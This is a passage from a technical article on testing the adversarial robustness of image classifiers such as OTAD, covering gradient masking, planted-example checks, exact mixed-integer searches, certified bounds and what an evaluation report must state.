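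Popovic and colleagues compared adversarially trained networks with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Under ten-step PGD, accuracy was 50.94% without the noise and 60.60% with one common form of it. When the attack averaged each gradient over 25 random draws, accuracy with the noise fell to 44.50%, below that of the network without it, so the apparent gain came from noisy gradients.

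Unlike that defence, OTAD with a reproducible solver is not random, but the checks have the same weakness for both because they only compare the attacks that the tester ran. For example, if every attack treats OTAD's neighbours as fixed, they can all miss the same adversarial examples without producing a warning sign.

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* shows a clear case of masking and the limits of the check that found it. Its PGD attack took 100 steps of size ε/10. SPSA averaged 16 random patterns for each gradient estimate, or 32 for kernel logistic regression, and used a finite-difference step of 0.001 at every budget below. The table gives, for two of the models, the percentage of KMNIST images (handwritten Japanese characters in ten classes) still classified correctly.

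| ℓ∞ budget | Laplace RFC, PGD | Laplace RFC, SPSA | Laplacian SVM, PGD | Laplacian SVM, SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 87.22 | 77.11 | 89.87 | 90.27 |
| 8/255 | 84.62 | 30.12 | 82.89 | 88.32 |
| 20/255 | 81.08 | 8.55 | 60.43 | 83.66 |
| 40/255 | 71.15 | 8.07 | 11.37 | 69.24 |
| 55/255 | 59.37 | 8.04 | 0.91 | 51.21 |

The Laplace RFC, a random feature classifier, combines 50,000 random waves, some of which oscillate extremely fast. The study attributes the masking to the distribution that produces these fast waves. A wave sin(wx) can have a slope as large as w, even if the wave hardly affects the label. SPSA's central difference with step c gives a slope of at most 1/c, however large w is. This limits the influence of the fastest waves on SPSA, while PGD follows their full slope.

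SPSA was much weaker than PGD against the support vector machine (SVM), which the study takes as a sign of sound gradients. However, at a budget of 40/255, SPSA failed on well over half of the images that have adversarial examples, so it could also have missed examples that PGD missed because of a faulty gradient. PGD's own success is better evidence of sound gradients, since it reduced the SVM's accuracy to less than 1% at the largest budget.

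### Planting a known adversarial example

A more direct check is to give the attack a model that is certain to have adversarial examples. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this for models that end in a linear layer. For each test image, their procedure has four steps:

1. Draw random points well inside the allowed region, and others at exactly distance ε from the image.
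2. Run the model without its last layer on all these points and record the features.
3. Train a new two-class linear layer to separate the inner points from the boundary points. Skip the image if perfect separation is impossible.
4. Scale the new layer's scores to the range of the original ones, then run the original attack on the modified model.

Each boundary point is now an adversarial example, so a sound attack should nearly always succeed. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%. They also run a random search with about as many queries as the attack uses, because passing the test is little evidence of a sound attack if random search can pass it too.

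The original attacks on 11 of 13 published defences failed the test. In one case, the attack found a planted example for only 4% of images. The evaluation code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After this was fixed and the number of PGD steps was raised from 20 to 75, the attack found a planted example for 100% of images, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

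Two flawed evaluations passed. One used a sound attack but gave it the model's predicted labels instead of the true ones, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test missed this error because the modified model classifies every clean image correctly. The other passed because the test was too easy for that defence, with random search succeeding more than 75% of the time. Four improved attacks failed the test although they had broken the real defences. A low score therefore undermines a claim of robustness but does not invalidate a successful attack.

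The tester can make the test harder by moving the new class boundary closer to the planted points. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time, then comparing the result with random search.

Although OTAD ends in a linear layer, as the test requires, the test would skip many images, including those where gradient attacks are least reliable. With l = 0 and a fixed neighbour set, OTAD's features vary in at most nine dimensions, and a linear layer usually cannot separate inner points from boundary points there when there are hundreds of them. In a flat region, all the features are identical, so no linear layer can separate them.

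The tester can instead choose a single point b within the budget whose feature z_b differs from the original image's feature z_a. No training is necessary, because the score

$$g(z)=\langle z_b-z_a,\; z-z_a\rangle-\tau\,\|z_b-z_a\|^2,\qquad 0<\tau<1,$$

is negative at z_a and positive at z_b. Moving τ towards 1 makes the test harder. If b has different neighbours from the original image, for instance because it lies towards a training image of another class, the test also shows whether the attack can cope with a change of neighbours. The exact derivative and BPDA may well fail this version while passing one that keeps the neighbours fixed.

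### Stronger searches for small models

For small models, the tester can compare an attack with a more thorough search. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) uses the fact that a network of rectified linear units divides image space into regions and is linear in each. Within one region, finding the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the label means solving one quadratic program for each wrong class.

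Their attack starts from the nearest training images of other classes and uses binary search to find a boundary point on the line to each. It then samples a point near the best adversarial example so far, solves the QPs for that point's region and keeps any shorter perturbation. On MNIST, it checked up to 500 regions from each of five starting points.

On a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, tested on 500 images with an ℓ2 budget of 2, the region search reduced accuracy to 3.2%. PGD with 10,000 restarts, the best of the rival attacks, reduced it to 53.6%. On a network trained against ℓ2 attacks, with a budget of 2.5, PGD with 10,000 restarts did slightly better than the region search, leaving 36.6% accuracy compared with 41.6%. This was the furthest the region search fell behind in any of the tests.

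The same method suits OTAD when l = 0, because finding the closest adversarial image is also a QP once the neighbours, the values u_i and the active set are fixed. Checking every region would give the exact answer, but Croce, Rauber and Hein consider this infeasible even for ordinary networks because there are too many regions.

A mixed-integer program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, can search many regions without solving each one separately. For OTAD with a fixed neighbour set, the difficult KKT condition is that each neighbour has either zero weight or zero slack. A variable b_i, equal to 0 or 1, can represent this choice:

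$$\min_{x',\,\lambda,\,t,\,b}\ \|x'-x\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le\lambda_i\le b_i,\quad 0\le s_i\le M(1-b_i),\quad \sum_i\lambda_i=1,$$

$$s_i=t-c_i-\frac{\|z_i\|^2}{2L}+\frac{1}{L}\Big\langle z_i,\sum_j\lambda_j z_j\Big\rangle .$$

Here x is the original image, s_i is the slack of neighbour i's constraint and M is a number larger than any slack that can occur. Other linear constraints keep pixel values valid, preserve the neighbour set and make a chosen rival class score at least as high as the true one. The program has only ten integer variables when K = 10, and its solution is exact for that neighbour set and rival class, up to numerical error. If M is too small, the program can exclude real adversarial examples.

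The program can also treat the values u_i as unknowns, because inequality (15) is linear in them. If it then finds no adversarial example within the budget, the image is safe for that neighbour set whichever valid solution OTAD's solver picks. If OTAD relaxed its constants to find the u_i, the program must use the relaxed inequality.

To cover the whole perturbation budget, the tester repeats the search for every neighbour set that a perturbation could produce. A training point can enter the set only if its distance from the original image is at most d_K + 2ε, where d_K is the distance to the K-th nearest training point. With K = 10, 12 such points give at most 66 possible sets, but hundreds give too many for an exact search.

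### Bounds from above and below

An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change the label, gives a lower bound. For OTAD, a simple certificate is the safe distance (d* − d_K)/2, under the conditions given in the section on its design. The mixed-integer program can give a stronger certificate, because a solver that stops early can still report a distance below which no solution exists.

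Suppose that, at some ε, certificates cover 300 of 1,000 images and attacks break 550. The true robust accuracy is then between 30% and 45%. The tester can spend the remaining time on the 150 undecided images. If an attack breaks a certified image, either the proof or the code contains an error.

The gap between the bounds may remain wide. Carlini and colleagues note that exact verification is often intractable even for modest networks, and that the best defences without proofs have far higher estimated robustness than the best defences with proofs. For OTAD-T, a certificate for changes to the pixels would also have to bound how far those changes can move the DML-net's output.

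### The cost objection

Such a test is slow because every query runs a solver. It would take months on OTAD-T, compared with hours on an ordinary network. Designers may object to so long a test, but a real attacker may care about only one image and can spend far longer on it than a tester can spend on each of a thousand.

A tester with a limited number of queries can test fewer images more thoroughly. Two million queries allow 2,000 for each of 1,000 images or 20,000 for each of 100. With 100 images, sampling error is up to about ten percentage points either way, compared with three for 1,000. That error is easy to calculate and is as likely to lower the measured robustness as to raise it, whereas too short a search can only raise it, by an unknown amount. The tester must choose the images at random before the attack starts, so that the selection does not favour easy or hard cases.

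An exact search may be feasible on a version of OTAD with fewer neighbours or smaller images, and would show how many adversarial examples the ordinary attacks miss. The small model's robust accuracy is weak evidence of the large model's, but an attack that does badly on the small model is unlikely to be adequate for the large one.

Faster solvers can remove much of the remaining difficulty. Croce, Rauber and Hein replaced the commercial solver Gurobi with their own GPU solver, which made their attack about 1,000 times faster. Their solver stops at moderately accurate solutions and drops a region once it has proved that the region contains no shorter perturbation. For OTAD, solving the equivalent QP over ten weights should also save a lot of time.

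The tester should also compare the two versions' features on a random sample of perturbed images, because confirming each success on the original code does not reveal adversarial examples that the faster version missed.

If the tester still cannot run a full test, they can report the accuracy reached so far as an upper bound and include the curve to show that the search had not finished.

### What a report must state

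- The solver, its version and settings, and the model's other constants, such as K, L and l for OTAD.
- The norm, the budgets and what the attacker knows.
- The number of test images, how the tester chose them, and accuracy on the unaltered images.
- The loss, step size, restarts, substitute gradients and number of solver runs for each attack.
- Robust accuracy from the worst result for each image, and how many images only one type of attack broke.
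- Accuracy plotted against queries and against ε.
- The planted-example score, the random-search score and the share of images skipped.
- The number of images on which the solver failed, and any certified lower bound.
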